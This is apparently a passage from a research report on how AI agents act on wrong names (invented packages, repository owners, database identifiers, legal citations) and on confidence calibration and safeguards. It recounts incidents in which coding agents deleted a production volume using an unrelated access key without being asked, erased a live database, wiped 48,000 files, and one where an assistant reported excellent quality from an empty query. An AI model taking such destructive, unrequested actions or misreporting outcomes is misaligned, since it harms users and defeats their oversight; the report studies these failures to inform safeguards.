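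However, the agents in these runs used older models, such as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The runs come from a collection of 80,036 that the cloud company Nebius released in 2024 and described in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. About four-fifths of the sampled runs also failed, and failed runs contain more bad calls.

Newer models make fewer of these errors. *StateMirror* also reports that in 79 of 475 runs by Qwen3.8-27B (17%), an automatic checker found a bad call that could be blocked. In the older sample, 44% of runs contained at least one bad call. The tasks differed, and the checker misses some errors (it found 72% of them in a test on failed runs), but even if it had missed half the affected runs, the newer rate would be about 33%. In another set of runs by the same model, the checker raised 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, and 46 of the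 actions it warned about failed as soon as the agent ran them.

When an agent's file operation fails, a bad path is the most likely reason. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), missing files or other resources caused 59.5% of failed file operations and 27.3% of failed shell commands. These percentages describe only failures, so they can't be used as *p*.

The start of a task may be the riskiest time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs in which seven leading models worked at the command line. Failures mostly came from epistemic errors, meaning errors in what an agent knows or believes, and typically began within the first few steps. They often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Early in a task, an agent has seen little of its environment and has to guess more of the names it uses. A directory listing is therefore more useful then than forty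 steps later, when most of the paths are already in the prompt.

Identifiers that belong to one organisation are even harder for a model to get right, because it can't have learned them in training. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory's data assistant that used Qwen3-32B and twelve tools, each of which accepted any text as an identifier. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible code for the station. The database returned no records for that code, and the assistant reported that quality was excellent, although the station had the most defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

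In the factory case, a read-only call failed silently, even though such calls seem safe to try without checking. The database responded correctly to the query, but it returned the same empty result for a nonexistent station as for a station with no records. If the tool had returned an error for an unknown station, the call would have failed visibly.

### What makes a wrong name more likely

An agent that checks only some names needs more than an average error rate, because the risk varies from name to name. One predictor is how new the subject is. All 16 models in the 2024 package study did worse on questions about topics and packages that had become popular in the previous year. In *LibEvoBench*, accuracy on functions that change between versions was lower for more recent versions of a library.

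Training cutoffs can't fully explain why models invent more names when asked about newer things. Churilov reused the 2024 questions, whose "recent" half dates from 2023, long before the newer models' release. The models still invented more names on that half, 3.1% compared with 2.3% for Stack Overflow questions. Cipollone and colleagues also found that training cutoffs didn't explain the decline in their test. A likelier reason is that people have written less about newer things, so a model has seen their names less often. If so, an old but obscure package carries the same risk, and an agent shouldn't skip the lookup just because the package is older than the model.

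Rarity would also explain why, in Churilov's test, questions based on package descriptions produced about twice as many invented names as popular Stack Overflow questions did. The factory's private codes are the extreme case because they were not in the model's training data.

Many wrong names are close to real ones or combine real parts in the wrong way. One agent in *StateMirror* tried to load `textual.src` when the folder was `src/textual`. Another wrote `from dvc import DVC`, although the package `dvc` contains nothing called `DVC`. Some wrong names are real in another language. In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python package names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

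Simple misspelling explains few of the invented names in that study. Only 13% were within two characters of a real package name, and almost half were at least six characters away. These distances are to the nearest real name, so they don't measure how often a model fused two real names into one.

The risk is also high when nothing real satisfies the request, as in the no-tool test. If no published package merges CSV files exactly as the user describes, a model may produce the name such a package would have. Models can also invent names when the right answer is unfamiliar. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) gave models documentation for newly added functions. In 63% of the cases where a model failed to use the new function, it invented another one. Models can make the same mistake when correcting an error. When *StateMirror*'s checker warned models about 100 bad calls, they fixed 95, but in four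 of the other five they replaced the missing name with a similar one that didn't exist either.

A model repeating a name is poor evidence that the name is real. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. An agent that asks its own model twice would therefore catch many invented names but miss the ones the model repeats every time.

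Checking a name with a second model is a better test, since 81% of the invented names in the 2024 study were each produced by only one of the 16 models. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, 88 of them for Python. Over half of the 104 differ by a single character from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. If so, several models can produce the same wrong name because they were trained on the same mistake.

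## Whether models look names up when they need to

An agent that checks only some names has to identify the ones it might have wrong and then look them up. A model can fail at either step. A better measure of its confidence might help if it can't identify doubtful names. If it identifies one but acts without looking it up, a better measure won't help, and the harness may have to force the lookup.

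### Signals for familiar names

Familiar and unfamiliar names produce different patterns of activity inside a language model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using Gemma 2, a family of downloadable Google models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler signals, to find signals that responded only to known names or only to unknown ones.

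Some signals worked for all four kinds of name. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to "Michael Joordan". The same two signals distinguished *12 Angry Men*, a real film, from *20 Angry Men*.

When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the unfamiliar-name signal, the smallest Gemma 2 model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the familiar-name signal, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

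Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline questions by default. Any question from a user activates signals that lead to an "I can't answer" reply, and signals for unfamiliar names reinforce them. A familiar name activates other signals that suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name signals. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin because nothing suppresses the default.

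This mechanism can misfire when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact it needs. When a user asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. His name had activated the familiar-name signals weakly, but enough to suppress the default. An agent could make the same mistake with a popular library whose name is familiar even when the function the agent needs is not.

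A model can also replace a rare name with a famous one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor, for which the model's most likely answer was Elon Musk.

### Recognising a name without acting on it

The steering experiments pushed the signals far beyond their usual levels, so they don't show how much the signals matter in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the main experiment on Gemma 2 and got a similar result. The model declined 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. They then changed the unfamiliar-name signal only at the name itself. Setting it to a high value within its normal range raised the share of questions declined by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while setting it far outside that range raised the share by 12 points.

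They also asked each question with both a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same game. The model was 11 points more accurate with the common names. Copying its whole internal state at the name from the common-name version to the rare-name version recovered nearly all of that difference, but copying only the familiar-name signal recovered none. The signal is useful for measuring familiarity, but on its own it does little to make the model answer well or decline.

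In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found an even wider gap between the information in a model's internal activity and the answers it gives. Brzezinka asked four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A simple classifier read each model's internal activity before the model had written a word. It scored at least 0.99 at telling famous names from invented ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

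The Bielik models often got famous athletes wrong too. Of the 42 famous athletes, the smallest model got all five answers right for none and the largest for 19. More lenient grading raised those figures to 6 and 33. An agent therefore shouldn't skip a lookup just because a name is familiar, since it may recognise a project and still not know who owns it.

Recognising a name can also lead a model to add details that nobody gave it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) first showed three current models the names of 995 public figures, one at a time, and told them not to guess. The models recognised 93–99% of the names.

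The models then read short texts about ordinary people, some of whom shared a public figure's name, and had to label each person using only the text. The models always followed the text when it contradicted what they knew about the public figure. But when the text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the public figure's occupation 17 points more often than when the person had an invented name. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with somebody famous stopped this. An agent that fills a gap in a request from memory may likewise use a detail that is true of someone else.

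### What agents say about their chances

A harness seldom has access to a model's internal signals, so developers usually ask the model how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the work was correct. This second agent could read the files but not run the tests. The last two columns show how well the estimates ranked successes above failures, on the same scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

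| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Ranking before the work | Ranking after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Inflated estimates can still be useful if failures tend to get lower estimates than successes. A developer can then use the model's record to correct them, for example by lowering 90% to 60% and 70% to 30%. Ding and colleagues made this kind of correction for factual questions. Here, Gemini's failures got barely lower estimates than its successes, so no correction can make its estimates a good guide to which work needs checking.

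For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished work raises a model's confidence because it looks plausible. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it listed was lacking an outside reference for the exact name of a setting, which is a good reason to look the name up. After seeing the finished code, the model raised its estimate to 82%. The code failed, though not necessarily because of that name.

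Asking models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for correct and faulty work by about the same amount, so it became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty work, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Looking something up can itself distort a model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs the model's code and returns the result. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a tool it could use when prompted, and after training to use that tool. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

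| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Web search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Web search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's score on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training, but it also made the model more confident in the answers it still got wrong. Xuan and colleagues think this happens because search results are noisy and usually contain something that seems to support an answer, while code returns a definite result that can contradict the model. They put database queries in the same class as code. If they are right, a registry query should be less misleading than a web search, because "not found" is hard to read as support. An agent that searches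 the web for Dana's address may become more confident in an address that belongs to a different Dana.

### Estimates that do better

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 papers and tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone. Averages over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

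They also show that an agent can judge each step well and still misjudge the whole task, because its errors are linked. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of two names right, and knows it. The chance that both are right can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how often it gets both wrong.

One method does better by ignoring the agent's statements about itself. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) recorded the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote during a task. From these probabilities they computed 48 figures, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and how high it was at the start and end. They then fitted a simple statistical model to past runs with known outcomes and used it to estimate the chance of success from those figures.

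The table compares this calibrator with stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success, so lower is better.

| Test | Calibration error: stated → calibrator | Ranking: stated → calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

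The improvement on HLE is less useful than the gains on the other two tests, where the calibrator also got better at telling good runs from bad ones. On HLE the ranking score barely rose, and when a model fails most questions, a calibrator can get close to the true average by predicting failure nearly every time. The method needs token probabilities, which not every provider releases.

Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Xuan and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and for confidence that matched the result, which cut calibration error by up to 68%. The improvement carried over from a fixed collection of documents to live web search.

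These methods mostly estimate whether a finished answer or task is right, but an agent deciding whether to look up a name needs an estimate for that name before it acts. Lin and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of failure would not be enough, because the agent needs to know whether acting differently now would change the outcome. Knowing that is close to knowing the value of a lookup.

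### Searching before cloning a project

GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects, identifies each one by its owner's account and its name, as in `owner/project`. People often remember only the project's name, so when they ask an agent to clone it (download a full copy), the agent has to supply the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents supply the right one.

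They first asked six models, without tools, for the command to clone each of 15 popular projects. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five projects from 2013 to 2018. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner in 100 attempts. Among the recent projects, the models got right only those that had appeared before the models' training data ended.

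Training dates explained less of the pattern for packages and functions. This may be because a model can often predict a package's name from what the package does, but can't predict who owns a project.

At 92.4%, a search is worthwhile by any of the earlier break-even figures. Spira and colleagues then tested whether agents would search. They ran Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, with three models, five recent projects and up to nine wordings of the request. The agent could search the web. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable address.

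| | Runs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the web first | 939 | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Did not search | 442 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The agent skipped the search in 32% of these runs, and only four of those 442 runs produced the right address.

The models chose when to search, so this isn't a randomised comparison, and the runs with a search may have differed in other ways, such as which project the user wanted. But if the models had skipped the search only when they already knew the owner, the runs without a search would have been mostly right. Almost all of them were wrong, so the models were skipping searches they needed. The gap also appears within a single model. In a separate set of runs on the ten projects from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never wrong when it searched and always wrong when it didn't.

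It is harder to tell from the figures how many of the 442 runs a search would have corrected. Given the plain instruction to clone a project that shared its name with others, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still chose the wrong one in 55% of runs. An agent in that position needs to ask the user which project they mean.

Models differed widely in how often they searched when given a plain instruction to clone the ten projects from 2025. Two Gemini and two GPT models searched in 59% to 99% of runs and were wrong in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong in 71.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% and was never wrong in the 155 runs that produced an address. Without tools, Opus had named the right owner every time for two of the ten projects, so it may have skipped some searches because it didn't need them, as supporters of selective checking hope models will do.

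The application running the model may also matter. Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs and gave a wrong address in 82% of the runs that produced one. Spira and colleagues consider the choice of application critical, but Gemini CLI was running an older Gemini model than Cursor CLI, so some of the difference could come from the model. In about a fifth of the Gemini CLI runs, the agent chose a real project that was not the one the user wanted, so cloning it would raise no error.

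The wording of the request had a large effect too. When the user said "clone" and the name of one project, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched in at least 94% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. When the user said "print a shell command to clone" the same project, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5.2 in none. A model knows the same amount about the project's owner under either wording, so uncertainty about the owner can't explain the change. Gemini and GPT-5.2 might have searched less when they only had to print the command because printing it does less harm than running it, but that wouldn't explain why Sonnet searched more.

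Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may search more readily. A harness could also require a search whenever the owner's name appears in neither the user's request nor earlier tool output, because the model must then have supplied the name itself. This rule doesn't rely on the model's choice or on a measure of confidence, and it would let the agent clone a project immediately when the user gives its full address.

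### Doubting when asked, but not when acting

The wording of a request can affect whether a model questions that something exists. Su (2025), in *Method-Based Reasoning for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o how to create a project in SuHongKey, a program that does not exist. The model typically replied that it couldn't find any documentation for it. When the request was longer, describing the creation of one project and then another before asking how to re-create a project in SuHongKey, the model tended to write detailed instructions. Both requests presuppose that the program exists, but the longer one gives the model more to work on besides the unfamiliar name. An agent's instructions are usually more like the longer request.

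Adding an instruction to check first that the program exists seemed to help, as the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.78. But there were only 20 runs, and Su scored the replies by how closely they resembled a reference sentence about verifying the program, so we can't tell from the averages how many replies caught the invented name.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a similar split in a larger experiment on risky actions. They collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Each run became three tests:

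- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description of the situation and the action, and judges whether the action is risky. Every model passed more than 98% of the time.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record of the run and makes the same judgement. The average pass rate was 78.2%.
- **Execution.** The model takes over the task just before the risky step and has to continue safely. The average pass rate was 13.3%, and the best model managed 25.6%.

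The tests probably exaggerate the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed the first two tests every time. The cases also came from runs in which an agent had already behaved badly, so the 13.3% doesn't apply to ordinary work. Even so, the models often recognised a danger in the record of a run and then took a similar risk when they were in control. More capable models were no better at closing the gap, although all the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025.

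Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18.3% to 55.2%. A separate verifier raised it to 79.6%. The verifier used the same underlying model, but it received a short, general description of each proposed action and only had to judge the risk. Tang and colleagues designed it this way because the models had done best on the knowledge test, where they judged short descriptions with no task to finish. For a request about SuHongKey, a harness could similarly leave out the user's task and ask a model only whether the program exists.

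## Wrong files and databases in incident reports

One rare, silent mistake can outweigh many harmless ones in the break-even calculation, but a mistake that rare may never appear in an experiment. Most evidence about the worst cases comes from public accounts by people who lost files or databases to an agent. In at least three of the five incidents below, the agent acted on the wrong target, but that target existed, so an existence check would have passed.

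### A folder that may never have existed

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was testing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), a copy of a press report, gives the following sequence of events.

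1. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. Gupta believes that the command failed and the agent didn't notice.
3. It ran commands to move the files into the new folder.
4. Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent couldn't find the files either, and told Gupta it had lost them.

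Gupta blamed the Windows `move` command. According to tldr's *move* page, the command puts a file into the target if the target is an existing folder, and otherwise renames the file. If the folder was missing, each file would have taken the same new name and overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last.

This explanation may be wrong. Gupta admitted to having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and used AI to help with the analysis. Programmers criticized the explanation in a discussion copied on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows shows an error and refuses to move several files to a single file name. Another pointed out that if Gupta were right, a file would have been left over, but none appears in the session's output. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

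If the folder was missing, listing it after running `mkdir` would have revealed the problem. The agent reported that it couldn't search outside the project folder, so the harness might have blocked the listing, but a refusal would also have been a reason to stop.

The agent could have built the check into the `move` command, with no separate lookup, by ending the folder's name with a backslash. The backslash marks the target as a folder, so `move` can't treat it as a new file name. When one of the programmers tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that the path couldn't be found and moved nothing.

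### Live data in place of test data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one customers were using. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

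When the agent ran into a problem with login details, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk from the hosting company Railway. It found an access key in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request containing only the volume's ID, a string that began `3d2c42fb`. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

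Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. His account and Crane's print the same request, so there is little doubt about what the agent did. They differ on the backups. Crane, writing before the recovery, had found none newer than three months old. Abdelwahab explains that the request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but that Railway also kept copies elsewhere and has since restored all the data. At the time, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases.

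There is less evidence about why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. That explanation is plausible, but a model can write one after the fact whether or not it matches what led to the action.

An existence lookup would have found the volume. Checking which environment used it would have been more useful, but no volume was the right one to delete, because nobody had asked the agent to delete any. The agent should have asked Crane before deleting anything.

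A key that worked only in staging would also have prevented the deletion of the production volume. Crane complains that every Railway key has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer keys limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the key creation process didn't make this option obvious.

In July 2026, another agent erased a live database by giving a tool its address where a disposable database's address belonged. Alexander Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian article whose title quotes the agent's admission that it was to blame for the database's destruction. The tool was Prisma, which manages a database's structure through migrations, a series of scripts that each make one change. Prisma can replay these scripts in a scratch copy called a shadow database, after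 erasing whatever is there.

The agent, Claude Opus 5, ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database as the shadow database. As designed, Prisma reset all 22 tables, which included the site's users and reviews, and began rebuilding them from outdated migrations. Two tables disappeared because those migrations didn't include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. The site was a personal project, and backups and other sources held much of the data.

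The command's name may make this mistake easier, because a "diff" normally just compares two things. A harness that sorts commands into reads and writes by name could easily classify this one as a read and allow it.

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original."

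The test copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. If `test\data` is a junction to `live\data`, deleting `test\data\prices.csv` deletes the live file. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the working files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The deletions also irreparably damaged the project's Git repository, which stored its earlier versions, and there was no remote backup.

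A directory listing might have made the agent more confident. A test copy should have files with the same names as the originals, and a listing of `test\data` would have shown those names.

### The incidents compared

The cause of the fifth incident is still unknown. On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Cross notes that there is no public information on which model Baude used or how it accessed the files. Claude may have confused two folders, or a fault in its file tools may have removed the wrong files.

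| Incident | Wrong reference | Did it exist? | Did an error appear? | What limited the loss? | Would an existence lookup have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The destination folder | Apparently not | Unclear | Gupta was using a separate test folder | Probably |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The volume's ID | Yes | No | Railway's off-site backups | No, but asking which environment used the volume might have |
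| Prisma, July 2026 | The shadow database's address | Yes | None reported | Backups and copies elsewhere | No, but checking the host and listing the tables might have |
| Junctions, September 2026 | Paths inside the test copy | Yes | None reported | Very little | No, but finding each file's real path would have |
| Baude, November 2026 | Unknown | The deleted files did | Unknown | Dropbox's old versions | Probably not, but a list of files to be deleted might have |

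Backups did more to limit these losses than any check by an agent. In the break-even formula, a backup reduces *L*, the loss from a mistake, even if nobody knows which name is wrong. But it only helps if the agent can't delete it. The September deletions destroyed the local Git history along with the files, while Baude's old versions survived because Dropbox kept them separately. An undo period like Railway's only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a missing folder of old notes could easily go unnoticed for longer than 48 hours.

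### Which mistakes become news

People post about an agent erasing their database but not about the hundreds of times it opened the right one. Without a count of those uneventful runs, we can't use these reports to estimate how often agents pick the wrong file, so they don't give us *p* or *q*. Four of the five incidents involved Claude models, but that doesn't show Claude is more dangerous than its competitors, since nobody has compared the number of incidents with the amount of work each model does.

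Incidents are also more likely to become public when the named thing exists. If an agent tries to delete a missing folder, it usually gets an error and nobody writes about it. If it deletes a real folder that belongs to someone else, somebody might. Existing targets would therefore dominate the news even if most wrong names referred to nothing. The incidents show that an existence check can miss very damaging mistakes, but not that it misses most mistakes.

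Most of the accounts are also one-sided. Only the PocketOS incident has detailed statements from both the customer and the company whose system carried out the deletion. The developer who lost 48,000 files has since deleted the Reddit post, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the story.

A larger collection would help with some of these problems, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. But Cyera sells software for controlling agents, and a collection of failures leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it is more useful for finding first-hand accounts than for estimating risk.

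### Finding out what a name leads to

When the target exists, the agent still needs to check whether it is the one the user meant. For a file, the first step is to find its real path, the location the computer reaches after following every link. For example, if `test\data` is a junction to `live\data`, Python's `os.path.realpath` turns `test\data\prices.csv` into `live\data\prices.csv`. A harness can then block changes to any file whose real path is outside the test folder.

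A safe delete has to check each item as it goes, because resolving only the folder named in the command can miss a junction inside it. In the example, `test` is an ordinary folder, so its real path is `test`, and the junction is one level down. When the delete reaches a junction, it should remove the junction and leave the folder it points to alone.

For a database, the agent can print the host, which is the server named in the address, and compare it with the one the live site uses. This check can miss a match because one database may have several addresses, so it helps to list the tables too. A scratch database shouldn't contain anything anyone wants to keep, so a table full of users is a reason to stop.

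But the agent also has to know what the command will do. If Claude knew that the address belonged to the live database but not that Prisma erases a shadow database, it would have learned nothing new from printing the host, and reading Prisma's documentation would have been more useful. Antipov reports that Claude mistook the live database for a temporary one, though the command is consistent with either mistake.

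Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to the customer's phone or a request to type the volume's name. An agent could probably type the name, but it would have to look it up first, which would help if the volume were called something like `production-bookings` and much less if it were called `volume-2`.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that the real command would delete. A dry run would have been useful to Baude if it had listed the current syllabus for deletion, because renumbering the pages of old notes gives no reason to delete anything.

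Somebody still has to read the list, and an agent that has misunderstood a folder may misread its contents too. The harness can help by having the agent first write down what it expects. If the agent expects to delete about 200 files and the dry run lists 48,218, the harness can stop it without checking any file names. The list should show real paths, because the September files would have looked like test files if listed under any other path.

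The dry run also has to interpret the command the same way as the real run. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a user's report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder. The folder existed and was the right one, so checking the intended path would have found nothing wrong. But the command had a backslash just before a closing quotation mark, which changed how Windows read the path, and the agent was also running the command from inside the folder. The deletions spread to the whole drive, reaching about 210,000 in 40 seconds.

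This time the command returned a failure code and the temporary folder was still there, so the agent concluded that the clean-up had failed. The error output also listed folders from across the drive, which should have been a warning. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a similar case from October 2025, in which Claude Code ran a delete command from the root directory of a Linux system. The log filled with "Permission denied" messages for system folders. Those errors covered only what the agent had failed to delete, so an agent would have been badly wrong to conclude from them that nothing had been deleted.

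A developer can avoid the quotation-mark problem by giving the agent a delete tool that takes the path as a separate argument, so the model doesn't have to write a shell command. If the tool also moves files to a recycling bin the agent can't empty, the user can get them back even when the path was wrong.

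## People and laws, where no program rejects a wrong name

A mail server delivers a contract to whichever Dana owns the address, and a court's filing system accepts a brief without looking up the cases it cites. Neither returns an error for a wrong name, so the mistake lasts until a person notices it. The wrong Dana may never reply, and the right one may wait a week before asking where the contract is. A judge or the other side's lawyers discover an invented case when they try to read it, and they may have to search several databases to be sure it doesn't exist.

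Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the mistake. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and can damage the reputations of judges credited with opinions they never wrote. In a $21 million London dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, for example, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

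The person who files the brief may lose less. In another case that AFP describes, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In the break-even rule, *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong name, should include other people's losses too. Suppose the loss from a lookup is 1, and the loss from an invented citation is 50 for the person who files it and 450 for everyone else. The agent should check any citation with more than a 2% chance of being wrong if it counts only the filer's loss, or more than a 0.2% chance if it counts everyone's.

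### Invented cases in court

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the fullest count in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up, usually a citation. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

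The quarterly number of cases may have peaked. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, and Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise, though, as late additions come in. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, found 2,184 cases in the database on October 12, so Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks. At least 33 of those must date from earlier quarters, because the fourth has only 117 cases so far.

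Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". But we can't calculate *p*, the chance that a citation is wrong, from the count, because the database can include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went through without a problem.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Yin conservatively estimates that authors cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025 alone, and that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

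### Rulings and the duty to check

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which one brief cited two cases that don't exist. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted checking too little but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court didn't establish where the cases came from, but repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

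In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The case apparently came from an AI-written answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). An agent could make the same mistake while appearing to check its work, because a search page that opens with a model's summary can supply a hallucinated name as easily as the agent's own memory can. The agent therefore has to find the court's decision itself.

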